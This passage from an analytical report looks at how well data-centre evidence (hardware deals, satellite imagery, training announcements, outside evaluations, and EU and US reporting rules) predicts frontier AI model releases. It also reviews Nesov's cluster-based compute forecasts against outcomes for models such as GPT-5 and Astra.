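A list of launches can show how often a hardware deal came first, but to calculate a likelihood ratio, a forecaster also needs to know how often labs sign deals when no launch is coming. SSI's TPU deal of April 2025 is one such deal, because SSI had released nothing 19 months later.

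Forecasters can avoid relying on memory by recording every large deal on the day it is announced, along with the event they are forecasting and a deadline, then checking the result when the deadline passes. The list will still miss undisclosed purchases and secret runs.

### Better evidence than a purchase

Satellite images and permits can show that a site has the power and cooling to run its chips. Epoch AI's *Methodology* says researchers look for cooling units with large fans, rows of backup generators and an electrical substation. From the number and size of the fans, they estimate how much heat the site can remove and therefore how much power its computers can use. The power estimate should be within a factor of 1.4 of the true figure about 80% of the time. To estimate when a building opens, Epoch AI normally adds 150 days to the date the roof is completed, and assumes a later opening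 if the cooling or power equipment has not appeared by then.

This method would have given useful warning at Abilene. Epoch AI lists the site as having 250,000 H100-equivalents on December 24, 2025. That is about 100,000 of the Blackwell GPUs installed there, close to the number OpenAI later said it had used for Astra. GPT-5.5 came out four months after that date, and Astra a little over eight months after. The date is uncertain, since Epoch AI expects its opening dates for the largest sites to be accurate to within three months only 80% of the time.

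Satellite evidence has other weaknesses. As of December 3, 2026, Epoch AI estimated that its database covered 46% of the world's AI compute, but the true share could be from 30% to 79%. Amazon's standard buildings can hold tens of thousands of chips without obvious cooling equipment outside. Permits show plans that may change. For example, Microsoft paused construction on the second phase of its Wisconsin site in January 2025. The tenant is often secret. SemiAnalysis, a research firm, has a similar model based on satellite images, but the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* notes that the firm sells the model to companies and does not publish it.

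A company's statement that training has begun is more direct evidence, and in the four cases described earlier it came between six weeks and nine months before a release. The wait can be very short if pretraining has already ended. In March 2026, an article reported that an OpenAI model code-named Spud had recently finished pretraining. GPT-5.5, released a month later, was that model, though Nesov thought at the time that it had come out too soon to be Spud.

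Developers also give new models to outside evaluators before release. OpenAI began recruiting outside experts to test GPT-4 in August 2022, about seven months before its launch. For o3, released in April 2025, METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, had about three weeks to test it. Outside testing is strong evidence that a finished or nearly finished model exists, but evaluators usually have to keep quiet until the launch, so the public may get no warning.

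Public sightings of test versions tend to come last among the signs of a release. In late April 2024, a model called "gpt2-chatbot" appeared on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare anonymous models. OpenAI launched GPT-4o about two weeks later and confirmed that it had tested a version there under a similar name. If such a sighting is 50 times as likely when a release is near as when it is not, it raises the forecast for the young lab from 3% to 61%. But this assumes the forecaster has identified the right company. One of the rumours about SSI in August 2026 concerned a remarkable model from an unnamed developer, and no SSI model followed.

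### Laws that require notice

Governments can require companies to report information that outsiders would otherwise have to infer. Under the 2023 US executive order, companies had to report both ongoing and planned training runs, and separately report the location and total computing power of their clusters. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed collecting these reports every quarter, including runs and cluster acquisitions planned for the next six months. Officials would then have had direct notice of what this report calls an imminent run, instead of guessing from a purchase.

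The department had not finalized the proposal when President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Even if it had, the reports would have gone to the government, so public forecasters would have gained little unless officials published them.

The EU's AI Act requires developers to notify the European Commission about certain models, but not about clusters. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training takes more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold, or of learning that the model will reach it. According to the Act's preamble, developers can know this before training ends because they allocate compute in advance. The duty has applied since August 2, 2025, and under the Act's timetable the Commission gained the power to enforce it with fines on August 2, 2026.

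A notification is still weak evidence of a frontier run, because the threshold is only a fiftieth of Grok 4's estimated training compute. Kumar and Manning forecast that a median of 77 models would have passed it by the end of 2026. The Act also requires the Commission to publish a list of these models, but the list need not include the training start date or the cluster used.

Sastry and colleagues discussed requiring both cloud companies and developers to report large training runs. That would help when a lab rents its chips, since officials could compare the two reports. They also considered an international registry of AI chips, which would make purchases easier to track but would not show how the owners used the chips.

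### How forecasts based on clusters have done

Nesov has published unusually specific forecasts of AI models based on the clusters that will train them. He estimates when a cluster will be ready, assumes about four months of training at 40% utilisation, and adds time for post-training. In *What o3 Becomes by 2028* (December 2024), he calculated that 100,000 H100s could do about 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP in four months. A one-gigawatt system would have five times as many chips, each two and a half times as fast, and could reach about 5 × 10²⁷.

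| Nesov's forecast | What happened |
| --- | --- |
| December 2024: models from clusters of 100,000 H100s would start to appear "imminently" and be "ubiquitous in 2025" | Grok 3 and GPT-4.5 came out in February 2025, but many leading models that year used much less compute |
| December 2024: one-gigawatt systems would produce models of 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP in 2026 | The largest used about 1.3 × 10²⁷, by his own later estimate |
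| Around the end of 2024: Anthropic's models of mid to late 2025 would use 5 × 10²⁶ to 10²⁷ FLOP | Epoch AI's speculative estimate for Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, is 1.5 × 10²⁶ |
| Early 2025: a GPT-5 with 100 times GPT-4's compute would probably not appear that year, and OpenAI would use the name for something else | Correct |
| July 2025: the Abilene campus might come online between February and June 2026 | About half its planned capacity was working in late May, and Epoch AI projected the rest for November |

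His forecast for early 2025 was good, since he expected the first models from the new clusters soon and two arrived within ten weeks. But he wrongly assumed that most developers would then train models of that size. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) noted that most leading models released in the two and a half years after GPT-4 had used less than three times its compute. The clusters of 100,000 H100s could have supported at least ten times GPT-4's compute.

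Epoch AI's explanation is that developers found a cheaper way to improve their models. Until about September 2024, they typically used 100 times as much compute for pretraining as for post-training. New reinforcement learning methods then let them cut pretraining compute roughly tenfold without losing performance. In Epoch AI's illustration, a model that had needed $200 million of pretraining and $2 million of post-training could now be trained with $20 million of pretraining and the same $2 million of post-training. OpenAI could have applied the same methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5, but that would have taken too much time and too many experiments while rivals were catching up. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* adds that companies were putting a lot of compute into the experiments that precede a large run.

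Nesov put more weight on the hardware needed to serve large models. In *Since the end of (very weak) training scaling laws*, he wrote that Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok 4 and especially GPT-5 were smaller than the best size for 2024's training compute. A lab with a big training cluster may still lack enough suitable chips to serve the resulting model to millions of users. Nesov estimated that a new kind of system takes six to nine months to go from first deliveries to public cloud access, and that installing enough of it for a large user base might take another 12 to 18 months. If he is right, a lab could have good reason to delay a release or train a smaller model for up to two years after the first chips arrive.

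These explanations could all be true together, even if the training clusters were on time. But Anthropic's hardware seems to have arrived later than Nesov expected. He thought its large Amazon cluster would be ready a few months into 2025. Epoch AI dates the first major capacity at the site in New Carlisle, Indiana, to June 23, a month after Anthropic released Opus 4. A four-month run starting that day would have ended in late October. Anthropic's later 2025 models may have used as much compute as Nesov predicted, but the company hasn't published the figures.

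Nesov's forecast for 2026 was about four times too high, if his more recent estimate in *Model Size Scaling in 2023-2031* is right. He had imagined a lab using 500,000 Blackwell chips for one run, while OpenAI described Astra's run as using more than 100,000. Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4, still the largest run on public record, is a tenth of his 2024 forecast.

Nesov did best when he inferred from a missing cluster that a model was unlikely. OpenAI had increased training compute about a hundredfold with each whole-numbered GPT model, which would have put GPT-5 at around 2 × 10²⁷ FLOP. Nesov first calculated that OpenAI could finish such a model in November 2025 at the earliest, if Abilene got 200,000 Blackwell chips early in the year. Then Bloomberg reported that the site would have only 16,000 GB200s by the summer. He concluded that a model of that size probably wouldn't appear in 2025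 and that "GPT-5" would be something else. OpenAI released GPT-5 that August, and it probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5.

Part of this forecast was easy, because Sam Altman had already said that GPT-5 was months away and would incorporate o3. The hardware figures were unclear. A GB200 contains two GPUs, so 16,000 of them could mean 32,000 chips, and Nesov soon raised his estimate for the summer to at least 100,000. Abilene didn't reach that number until December, by Epoch AI's count. The conclusion about GPT-5 still held, because OpenAI lacked the necessary hardware under every version of the numbers. A finished cluster only makes a run of a given size possible, so it is weaker evidence than a missing cluster, which can make the run nearly impossible.

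Epoch AI also made a successful forecast in the opposite direction. In September 2025 it predicted that GPT-6 would probably use more training compute than GPT-4.5, and OpenAI later called Astra's run its largest ever. Epoch AI cited the new clusters, but it also had a reason to expect OpenAI to use them for a bigger model. Compute for the new kind of post-training was growing about tenfold every four months, and at that rate it would soon take up a large part of the training budget. Further progress would then require bigger runs again.

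Nesov's record suggests that a training run is likely to use well below the ceiling for its cluster. If SSI's run also used a quarter of its ceiling, it would take about 3.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP, less than Grok 3 used in 2025. That estimate could be too low, because a lab with no customers might put a larger share of its chips into one run than OpenAI does. But even the full 1.4 × 10²⁷ FLOP would only roughly match Nesov's estimate for the largest models of 2026, and SSI might not have the hardware for such a run until 2028.
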